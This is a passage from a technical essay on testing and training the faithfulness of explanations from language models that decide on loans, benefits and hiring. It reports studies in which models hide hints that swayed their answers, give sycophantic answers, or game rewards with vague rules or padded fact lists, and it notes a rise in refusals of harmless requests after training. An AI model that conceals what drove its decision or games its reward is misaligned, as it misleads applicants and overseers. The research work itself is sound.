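| Role-playing model with a real opening message | 59.9% |
| Role-playing model with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Larger and newer role-playing model with personas | 63.3% |
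| Fine-tuned model | 68.4% |
| Larger fine-tuned model | 75.0% |

This comparison probably favors the fine-tuned simulators somewhat, since their training messages came from the same collection as the test requests. It still suggests that a bigger model is no substitute for data from real people. Suh and colleagues also found a warning sign that is easy to check for. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when talking to the fine-tuned one, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the others. A lender could likewise test its model on simulated applicants not used in its training.

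The gains were largest in creative writing, role playing and editing. Mathematics, coding and numerical accuracy did not improve significantly, so the assistant seems to have become better at dealing with people without becoming more correct. This is a serious limit for a system that decides on loans or treatment.

A simulated user can also provide the reward itself. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write down a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each reply. Using these ratings as the reward produced assistants about as good as those trained with separate judges, with less than half the computation. The ratings were only moderately accurate. Their correlation with the reference ratings was 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the size of the simulator, compared with 0.37 to 0.42 for models that were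 only told to act as users. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred the reference ratings from real conversations, so they didn't come from the users themselves.

Naous and colleagues also limited the simulated user's thoughts to problems that a real user could notice, such as a wrong format or an ignored instruction. This is sensible for predicting satisfaction, but errors the user can't see don't lower the rating. For example, an applicant who reads a polite refusal letter can't tell that the model counted one of her debts twice.

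Calibrating a simulated reviewer more closely to real ones doesn't stop it from accepting wrong answers with well-chosen quotations, because real reviewers accept them too. Giving a simulated loan officer the applicant's file and a program that checks each figure in the stated reasons against it would make the officer less realistic but improve its feedback on the reasoning. That feedback would still cover only whether the reasons are true. Finding out whether they drove the decision requires a different test, such as asking a second model to use the stated reasons to predict what the first will decide when the case is changed.

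## Testing whether the stated reasons drove the decision

A stated reason implies something about other cases. If a model refuses a loan because debt payments take up 60% of the applicant's pay, it should approve the same applicant once the payments fall to 30%. Deleting a sentence about her religion should change nothing. Anyone who can run the model again can check both predictions in four steps:

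1. Run the model on a case and keep its decision and its stated reasons.
2. Change one feature of the case and leave the rest alone. The changed version is a *counterfactual*.
3. Show a *predictor* (a person or a second model) the original case, the decision, the reasons and the changed case, and ask what the model will decide on the changed case.
4. Run the model on the changed case and compare.

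Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes it from forward simulation, in which the predictor uses the reasons to predict the decision on the original case. Forward simulation is easier to pass because the reasons may reveal the decision.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that the reasons helped, since the predictor may have guessed from the file. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor P therefore answers twice, first without the explanation e and then with it:

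ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original case, y is the model's decision on it and x′ is the changed case. The effect of the explanation is the accuracy of the second set of predictions minus the accuracy of the first.

Suppose a model refused the loan file with €2,400 of monthly debt payments. Its justification cites only the debts, but the real cause was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Without the model's stated reasons, the predictor expects every decision to stay the same.

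| Change to the file | Predicted without the reasons | Predicted with the reasons | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments cut to €1,200 | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Sentence about religion deleted | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Late payment removed | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Purpose of the loan changed | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The predictor is right in three of the four cases without the reasons and in two with them, so the justification has an effect of −25 percentage points. A justification that named religion as the cause would have made all four predictions correct, for an effect of +25 points. The last two changes contribute nothing to either effect, so a test made up only of such changes would give every justification the same score.

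The result also depends on the predictor. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes/no questions that require some background knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as reasoning traces did. People also predicted better with explanations, although the models they were predicting are now old. A developer who compares two sets of explanations should therefore use the same predictor and the same changed cases for both. Even then, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a model acting as predictor can make its predictions without using the explanation.

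### Telling an effect from chance

Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test to separate real effects from chance flips in their loan decisions and in similar decisions about hiring and university admissions. The test ignores pairs in which the decision stayed the same and compares the number of flips in each direction. Suppose a sentence about religion flips 100 of 2,500 loan decisions, 60 towards approval and 40 towards refusal. If the sentence had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. That isn't convincing if the developer has tested twenty features, because about one would show such a split by chance. The researchers therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests.

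Comparing several versions of a case can also make chance variation look like bias. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave models hiring, lending and medical cases, each in six versions that differed only in the person's name. An early draft reported a substantial disparity because the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the gap between two runs of the same case. But the range of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two, so chance explained nearly all of the disparity. After the researchers corrected for this, the clearest effects in 7,909 decisions were small ones in hiring, where names that suggested white men received the lowest scores.

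### Planted hints

In the best-known experiments of this kind, researchers plant the feature. In 2023, Turpin and others showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning trace. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others measured how often models mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training rewarded the models for using hints, they used them more often but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

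*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The share of influential hints that a model mentioned ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. For hints that gave the user's own opinion, the average was 53.9%.

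A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress it. But final answers are much shorter than the traces, so some of the omissions may be ordinary summarizing. In either case, an applicant who sees only the justification would usually not learn about the hint, and a developer who tests only the trace would miss the omission.

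These percentages are approximate. In a separate analysis, Young applied three methods of classifying mentions to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance (kappa = 0.06). The rate of mentions also depends on the kind of hint. Cornish and Rogers found that, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

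### Reasons for ordinary choices

A real application contains many features that could each affect the decision, and nobody planted them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred which one mattered from a large number of choices. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers then fitted a formula to the choices:

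log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is how many levels A is ahead of B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight the choices imply for that attribute. The product β_f d_f is the attribute's contribution.

Suppose a hiring model's past choices imply weights of 0.6 for test scores, 0.5 for references and 0.9 for experience, with β₀ at zero. Candidate A is two levels ahead on test scores and one ahead on references, while B is one level ahead on experience. Test scores contribute +1.2, references +0.5 and experience −0.9, for a total of 0.8, which gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. If the model chooses A and its stated main reason is references, that reason doesn't match the largest contribution, which came from test scores.

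The formula predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred one only 61% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random, because when one of the four attributes was irrelevant, such as the thickness of a label's border, they named it less than 0.5% of the time. The inferred attribute is an estimate, so the formula may be wrong in some of the mismatches. The models in the study came from four families and were all fairly small.

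### Rewarding traces that make the model predictable

A developer can also use the test as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a reasoning trace when it lets a second model predict what the first will do on a changed input. Their method repeats five steps:

1. **Make pairs of inputs.** In one version, a program adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". The counterfactual is the same question without the hint. In the other version, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
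2. **Run the model on both.** It writes a trace and an answer for each input. Every question has two options, so a hint can only move the answer towards it or away from it.
3. **Score the trace.** The predictor sees the original question, the trace, the answer and the changed question. The trace counts as faithful if the predictor correctly names the model's answer to the changed question.
4. **Rewrite the failures.** An untrained copy of the model rewrites each unfaithful trace so that it openly states the influence of the hint. It tries up to ten times, until the predictor gets the answer right.
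5. **Train on both kinds.** Faithful traces become more likely and unfaithful ones less likely.

The score in the third step is

F_with = 1 if the predictor is right with the trace, and 0 if it is wrong

The predictor also makes a prediction without the trace, which gives F_without. A difference F_with − F_without of 1 means that the trace helped the predictor, and a difference of −1 means that it misled the predictor. For each example, the training then minimizes

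L = −R log p(faithful trace and answer) − λ R log(1 − p(unfaithful trace and answer) + ε)

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the faithful trace, and the second falls as it becomes less likely to write the unfaithful one. Setting λ = 0.4 gives the second term less weight. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. R is the example's weight, which rises to 5 when the trace determined whether the prediction was right or wrong.

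Suppose a loan file includes the remark "the branch manager recommends approval". The model approves the loan and cites the applicant's long credit record in its reasoning trace, but it refuses the same file without the remark. Given this trace, a predictor predicts approval both times, so the trace scores 0. In the rewritten trace, the debts alone would justify refusal, but the model is following the manager. Given that trace, the predictor correctly predicts a refusal without the remark. The rewritten trace gets the higher weight because the predictor would have been wrong without a trace.

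Giving more weight to examples that the predictor gets right only with the trace also trains the model to follow hints. These are usually examples where the hint changed the answer, because the predictor otherwise tends to guess correctly without the trace. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of hints roughly constant in the larger models. A higher weight could make a model more open about hints and also more dependent on them.

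### Large gains on hints, small ones elsewhere

If hints change 20% of the answers, a predictor that always says "the hint made no difference" is 80% accurate and useless. Hase and Potts therefore measure the results on hints with the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of influential hints that the predictor detects. A false alarm occurs when the predictor flags a hint that made no difference. The useless predictor detects nothing, so its recall and G-mean are both 0.

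Training raised the G-mean for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by about 35 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. In the logic set, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Predictions made without the trace hardly improved, so the gain came from information in the traces. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually changed by no more than 2 points.

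In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the last donut although her husband had said he was saving it. The user added, "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model answered no and called the offense minor. After training, it first argued that most people would find the act unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered no.

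Much of the method's efficiency came from rewriting the traces. In one comparison, training with rewritten traces reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while ordinary reinforcement learning with eight rollouts per question needed more than ten. On types of hint absent from training, scores were 81% with rewriting and about 67% without it. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the traces from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting barely changed their length. For another model, Qwen3-235B, describing the test in the prompt raised the G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

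Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points on the related questions written by a language model, and part of that gain came from answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning trace. Accuracy did not rise on MMLU. Training on hints didn't help with these questions either.

Hase and Potts offer a likely explanation. In a further experiment, they put the hint only in the changed question, so the model had to describe in advance how a hint would affect it. It could only guess which hint to discuss, and a wrong guess didn't help the predictor. A trace can't cover every possible change to a case. In lending, however, the developer knows some of the important ones beforehand, such as changes to the applicant's religion, race or sex, and could train on those directly.

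Training helped less with hints against an answer, such as a code comment that marks an option as "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". For Qwen3-235B, it raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. The model had trained on these same negative hints and fitted its training questions perfectly, but it did not generalize well to new questions. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. This weakness would matter in lending, where a file may well contain remarks such as "do not approve".

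### Explanations that misled strong predictors

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes that nobody had planted. An investigator model read a target model's responses to real user requests and flagged unexpected behavior. It then edited the prompt in several ways and sampled new responses to each version. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

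The researchers used the results for two kinds of training. In the first, a model saw its own response and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change its behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had moved the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had moved it by at most 15. After training on about 37,000 to 40,000 such questions, two Qwen models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same text.

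This ability carried over unevenly to hints, which the training did not target. When a user's opinion had changed the answer, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, reported the influence 82% of the time, with 9% false alarms. Before training, it had reported an influence in every case. Qwen3.5-397B improved only from 0% to 11%, because it still almost always reported no influence.

In the second kind of training, the models learned to write full explanations by imitating the investigator's reports. Karvonen and colleagues then gave these explanations to five predictors of different strengths. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the original exchange alone. The trained models confidently named specific causes and were often wrong. Strong predictors already did well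 without help, so they had less room to improve, and acting on a false detail was more likely to make them less accurate.

The results on hints also show that a model can learn to give the expected kind of explanation without learning when it is true. After training, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion as a reason in 84% of the cases where it had affected the answer and in 82% of those where it hadn't. The larger model distinguished the two better, at 61% and 31%.

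Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model knows things about its own decisions that an outsider can't. They trained a different model on the same yes/no data about the target model, and it predicted the target's behavior as well as the target itself did. Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve an outside predictor's accuracy. For now, a model's account of its own decision seems closer to an informed guess than to an inside report, so a developer should check it as they would anyone else's.

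### Matching general rules to behavior

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models to explain their behavior in general, not a single decision. A model states a rule for a type of request, such as requests for hateful content. Separately, it responds to one such request without seeing the rule. A scoring function φ measures how well the rule and the response agree, and the training minimizes the negative of its average:

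L = −E[φ(rule, response)]

The developer can improve agreement by changing the rule to fit the behavior (*explanation training*), changing the behavior to fit the rule (*behavior training*), or doing some of both.

In one experiment, the model had learned to imitate coins with different biases and had to state the bias of each. φ was the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under its stated bias. If the flips are heads, heads, tails, a stated bias of 0.7 gives them a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, compared with 0.125 for a fair coin, so 0.7 scores higher. For coins not used in this stage of training, the fit between stated and actual biases (R², which is 1 for a perfect match) rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

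The other experiment tested refusals. A separate model, Gemini, read the stated rules and wrote requests that a model following them should refuse. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 36% of these requests. After explanation training it refused 92%, mainly because its rules had become more accurate. It still answered 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. Behavior training lowered the success rate of harmful requests on a safety benchmark from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from about 1% to 10%.

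The simplest way for a model to earn this reward is to give a vague rule. In early runs, the models often drifted towards rules like "be safe", which fit almost any response. Pres and colleagues therefore required each rule to specify what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. The training data also has to include both cases the model refuses and cases it approves. If a lending model's data included only approved applicants, "I assess affordability carefully" would score as well as "I refuse when payments exceed 40% of pay".

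### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what changes between cases, what text the model writes and how training scores that text.

| Training | What changes | Text that the model writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts, hints | One planted sentence | Trace for one answer | G-mean up about 35 points |
| Hase and Potts, related questions | Almost anything in the question | Trace for one answer | Accuracy up about 2 points |
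| Karvonen and colleagues, explanations | One of many details in a real prompt | Report written after the answer | Helped weak predictors, misled strong ones |
| Pres and colleagues, explanation training | The request, within a known category | General rule | Correctly predicted refusals up from 36% to 92% |

The large gains came where the model could tell what it had to explain. A planted hint stands out from the question, and a rule about refusals has to cover only one kind of choice. In a long conversation, the model has to find the right cause among many possible ones.

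The training signal may also matter. Hase and Potts reward a trace only if it leads to a correct prediction, and Pres and colleagues reward a rule only if it agrees with behavior. The explanations in Karvonen and colleagues' study came from imitation, which teaches a model what a good report looks like but doesn't specifically penalize naming a false cause. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

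Loan decisions are closer to the easier settings because they have a fixed list of fields and two main outcomes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Mayne and others, which used structured tables as inputs and found that models' explanations did help to predict their decisions. Free-text notes in a loan file would make prediction somewhat harder. A lender should test its explanations on a strong predictor, because a weak one may reward confident claims that would make a stronger one less accurate.

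### Which steps changed the answer

All of these tests change the case. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead leave the case alone and measure how much each step of a trace affects the answer:

importance of a step = chance of the final answer after the step − chance before it

To estimate these chances, they have the model continue the trace 50 times from each point and count how often it reaches its original answer. This lets the model go on reasoning, unlike the causal importance measure of Yu and colleagues, which cuts the trace and forces an immediate answer.

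Two steps in a model's trace on a geometry problem look almost the same. In one, the model writes that it may have misunderstood the setup and will check again. In the other, it writes that it may have misplaced point A. The first step didn't change the chance of the final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be 95% sure that it moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In a small Qwen model's traces on mathematics problems, only about 2% of steps qualified. The researchers then asked model judges to find these steps from the text, and scored the judges' rankings with a measure that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one. Because the labels come from sampling, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.5 to 0.6. The best judge, with 27 billion parameters,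 scored about one-ninth of this ceiling.

Training a model specifically for the task helped, mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Scores on those traces reached 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling, compared with only 0.07 to 0.10 on traces with a right answer. Of the top 0.5% of steps selected by the better trained models, 55 to 60% were consequential in wrong-answer traces but only 8 to 16% in right-answer traces. Among judges without special training, larger ones did better, so a frontier model might narrow the gap. But making the specially trained models larger had little effect, which may mean the text doesn't contain much of the information needed.

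A judge can still check whether a step is true, but a true step may not have influenced the decision. Adding up the debts may be essential to a loan decision, yet the step has zero importance by this measure if the model would have reached the same answer from any earlier point. The result is a reason not to use a judge to decide which true steps deserve credit for the decision. It also matters for process reward models trained on sampled continuations, like the one by Wang, Li and colleagues, because they have to predict from the text how promising each step is. Sampling is more reliable but takes more computation. For a loan trace with eight steps, 50 continuations from each of nine points come to 450 runs. A lender could do that for an audit but hardly for every rollout in training.

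Sometimes no step in a model's reasoning trace affects its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one step that affected the answer. When the prompt hinted at an answer, only 15% did, and even a sentence that mentioned the hint usually had no effect.

A model may have settled on its answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could often predict a small model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began its reasoning. Predictions were nearly perfect for questions about anachronisms and social behavior, but much weaker for logic puzzles, where the models benefited more from reasoning. The researchers then altered this activity to push models towards the wrong answer. Sometimes the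 model invented a false fact to support that answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Other times it stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A check for soundness would catch both errors, but it would not catch a model that settles on the right decision first and then writes a sound argument for it.

### Faithful reasons can still be bad

A lending model can pass the counterfactual test while giving a discriminatory or false reason. One that writes "I refused her because of her religion" passes if deleting the sentence about religion reverses the decision. One that reports a debt ratio based on misread pay also passes if its decisions follow that ratio. Hase and Potts deliberately leave open what counts as a good reason. In the donut example, their trained model still gives in to the user, but a reviewer can now see this and reject the answer.

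A pass also covers only the changes that someone tried. If a model uses an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for religion, deleting the sentence about her religion will not change the decision, and a justification that cites only her debts may pass. A developer who suspects this has to change the postcode too.

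## Testing an explanation against the decision rule

When a language model makes a decision, a developer can test its stated reasons by running it again on changed cases. Explanations of many public benefits decisions are easier to check because a program can apply the agency's written eligibility rules, and the language model only explains the result. The program can then compute exactly what would have changed the decision.

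*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example from US public housing. A family has assets above the limit of $100,000 and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough to bar the family. Gemma-4-12B, an open model with the rules and the application in its prompt, explained that the family's assets were over the limit. This is true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will still refuse it for owning a home.

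This explanation is factually accurate and reports a rule that led to the refusal, but it has a fault that appears only when someone acts on it.

### Recourse validity

*Recourse* is something a person can do to get a different decision. An explanation has *recourse validity* if some change to the facts it cites, with the request itself unchanged, would reverse the refusal:

RV = 1 if D(y) = "allow" for at least one case y that differs from x only in the cited facts, and 0 otherwise

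Here D is the decision rule and x is the refused case. The cited facts exclude any that define the request, such as the kind of aid a student applies for. A student with a bachelor's degree can't get a Pell Grant, a US grant for undergraduates. The student might get another kind of aid, but that would be a different request.

In the housing case, an explanation that cites only the assets has an RV of 0, because the home disqualifies the family regardless of its assets. An explanation that cites both the assets and the home has an RV of 1.

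One true reason is not enough here because either rule alone is enough to refuse the family. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of pay, and also anyone in the first three months of a job. An applicant with a new job and high debts could fix only one of these problems and still not get the loan. If the second rule instead required €2,000 a month to remain after debt payments, a single reason could be enough. Someone who earns €4,000 a month and cuts her payments from €2,400 to €1,200 would satisfy both rules, since both depend on her debts.

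In general, a single reason gives recourse only if it shares a fact with every other reason for the refusal, so a developer can tell from the rules alone which refusals need a fuller explanation.

### True reasons and useful ones

Arunkumar V's benchmark covers seven rule systems. Three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, for 95 to 100% of refusals with several independent reasons, no single correct reason was enough. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, so any one of them was enough.

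Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals drawn from 420 cases, half of which had several reasons for refusal. One of them, Qwen3-14B, also listed the facts cited in each explanation, including its own, and a program calculated recourse validity from the list. The author labeled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict as Qwen3-14B's 95% of the time.

The study then tested whether ordinary checks could find the explanations that gave recourse. It measured each check by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random valid explanation above a random invalid one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect check has 1. When a refusal had only one reason, checking whether the explanation named a rule that caused it gave an AUROC of 0.93 for small open models. When there were several reasons, the same check gave 0.49 across all 20 models. Of the 17,859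 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused.

Model judges had the same difficulty when asked about correctness. Three judges rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether their reasons were true and on whether changing exactly the facts they named would get the request allowed.

| Judge | AUROC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUROC, "Would acting on them work?" |
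|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for true reasons. That isn't really a mistake, since most of the reasons were true. The second question worked much better, but only with a strong enough judge. Qwen3.8-27B did far worse than Gemma-4-31B despite being nearly as large, and the exact calculation revealed the difference.

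### Stronger models and longer lists

On refusals with several reasons, the five frontier models gave recourse 92 to 99% of the time. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters ranged from 44 to 97%, and smaller ones from 23 to 70%. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of four open models from between 40 and 77% to between 89 and 99%.

All of them did worse as the number of independent reasons grew:

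| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The frontier models used little reasoning in these runs. With more reasoning on the hardest cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76% to 78%.

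Adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for every rule raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had room to improve, and by at most 5 points for the frontier models. The small models then cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference, perhaps because they still stopped at the first problem they found.

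Giving a model the complete list of reasons worked best. Three small models that received the list from the program averaged 95%. An agency that already runs its rules in software could supply the list the same way, and the language model would then only have to put the reasons into readable sentences.

Even a valid explanation might not contain usable advice, because recourse validity requires only that some change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation never suggests it. When the program applied the exact changes the three small models had proposed, the request succeeded only 17 to 21% of the time, whereas the same explanations had recourse validity of 25 to 34%.

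Some applicants have no recourse, because their citizenship or a permanent ban is enough for a refusal even if they fix everything else. This was true of 45% of the food assistance refusals with several reasons, 70% of those for student aid and 86% of those for housing. These figures count every possible combination of facts once, so they don't show how common this is among real applicants. A good explanation would tell these applicants that no change will help, but the benchmark didn't measure whether models do this.

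### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right covers at least decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects.

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false.

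The Court of Justice held that the person concerned had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit profile, a national court may find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

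The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is called faithfulness in work on model explanations. The ruling doesn't guarantee anyone a route to approval, because the main purpose of the right is to let people understand and contest a decision. It also doesn't address refusals with several independent reasons. Telling the housing applicants only that their assets were too high would be true, even though lower assets wouldn't have changed the result. It remains open whether that partial answer is enough, but a family that knows only one of the reasons can't contest the other.

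National courts are now applying the ruling. In October 2026, Germany's top civil court rejected a blanket trade-secret defense by the credit bureau SCHUFA (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The bureau must explain how it weighs each type of data, and an appeal court in Dresden must rehear four cases.

The GDPR may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned that the European Commission's reform proposal would turn the ban on fully automated decisions, with its limited exceptions, into a permission with conditions. EU governments seem to have dropped that restructuring early on (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). Their June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would still let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could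 make it. The governments agreed on their position in October, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own in February. The existing articles and the 2025 ruling apply until the governments and Parliament agree on a final text and it takes effect.

US credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and official guidance advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar V points out that a lender can follow this advice and still leave the applicant without recourse if more than four reasons are each enough for a refusal.

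### Recourse validity as a training reward

Arunkumar V used recourse validity only to evaluate models, so its use as a training reward is an inference from those results. In the usual training loop, the reward for each explanation could come from three steps:

1. A program applies the rules to a case, refuses it and calculates every independent reason.
2. A second model lists the facts that the policy's explanation cites.
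3. The program checks whether some change to those facts would reverse the decision.

The policy could game this reward by listing every fact in the file. Citing an extra fact can never lower recourse validity, and an explanation that cites every changeable fact always passes if recourse exists. The reward therefore needs a measure of *precision*, which is the share of cited facts that belong to some reason for the refusal. Multiplying the two would remove most of the gain from listing everything. Suppose the housing file contains ten facts, and only the assets and the home led to the refusal:

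| Facts cited | Recourse validity | Precision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Assets and home | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All ten | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Averaging the two scores would work less well. The explanation that cites only the assets would get 0.50, although changing the assets alone would still leave the family refused, and the one that lists everything would get 0.60.

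The product gives no credit for partial progress. If a small model gives recourse in 12% of attempts on a case with four or more reasons, all eight of its rollouts will fail and score 0 about 36% of the time, which leaves the optimiser with nothing to reinforce. Replacing recourse validity with the share of independent reasons that the explanation addresses would help, because an explanation that covers three reasons out of four would then score higher than one that covers only one.

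The model that lists the cited facts is another weak point. In the hand-labeled sample, its errors caused eight invalid explanations to be counted as valid and only one valid explanation to be counted as invalid. Training could favor explanations that benefit from such errors, much as it exploits the errors of a lenient judge. A stricter reward would apply the changes proposed in the explanation and check whether the request succeeds. It would also need a penalty for unnecessary changes, or the policy could earn the reward by telling applicants to change everything.

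### Decisions that no program can run

Most decisions about people don't come from rules that a program can run. A judge who sets bail or a doctor who chooses a treatment weighs considerations that nobody has fully written down. A lender can use a program to check its debt limit, but not to check an underwriter's view that a job is stable. Even in public housing, someone has to decide whether a home is suitable to live in before the program can apply the rule. The benchmark also simplifies its rules, using at most ten facts per system and treating every food assistance applicant as living alone.

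Rerunning a language model on changed cases is less exact, because its answers may vary between runs and it may rely on a detail that nobody thought to change. A strong judge with written criteria could estimate whether acting on an explanation would work. Without the rules, even a good model gives much worse explanations. Gemma-4-31B gave recourse in 97% of refusals that had several reasons when the rules were in its prompt, and in 58% when it saw only the request and the decision. For public housing, its score fell from 100% to 15%.

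## Combining the scores in one training run

A lender that wants a model to make good decisions and give good reasons can use program checks, judges, step scores and simulated results. But training requires a single reward for each output, and how the developer combines the scores determines which mistakes the model learns to repeat.

### Three formulas applied to four notes

Approval is the right decision for the loan file with €1,200 of monthly debt payments. Suppose a simulator plays out the loan separately for each note the model writes. The outcome score O is 1 if the model approves an applicant who repays or refuses one who would have defaulted, and 0 otherwise. A judge also gives the reasoning a score P from 0 to 1.

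A *weighted sum*, in the form that Palandye and colleagues used, adds the two:

R = (1 − λ)O + λP

A *gated* reward pays for reasoning only when the outcome is right:

R = (1 − λ)O + λ × O × P

A *multidimensional* reward replaces the single judgment P with several scores d_k, each with its own weight w_k:

R = (1 − λ)O + λ × Σ w_k d_k

In this example, factual accuracy has a weight of 0.6, logic 0.2 and clarity 0.2, and λ is 0.5. The two careful notes each score 1.0 for accuracy, 0.8 for logic and 0.7 for clarity, for a weighted total of 0.90. The careless note scores 0.4 on each dimension, so its total is also 0.4. The polished note is very well written, but it counts every debt twice, and its decision is to refuse an applicant who would have repaid. It scores 0, 0.8 and 1.0, for a total of 0.36. A judge that gives only one overall score mistakenly gives it 0.8.

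| Note | O | P | Weighted sum | Gated | Multidimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, loan repaid | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
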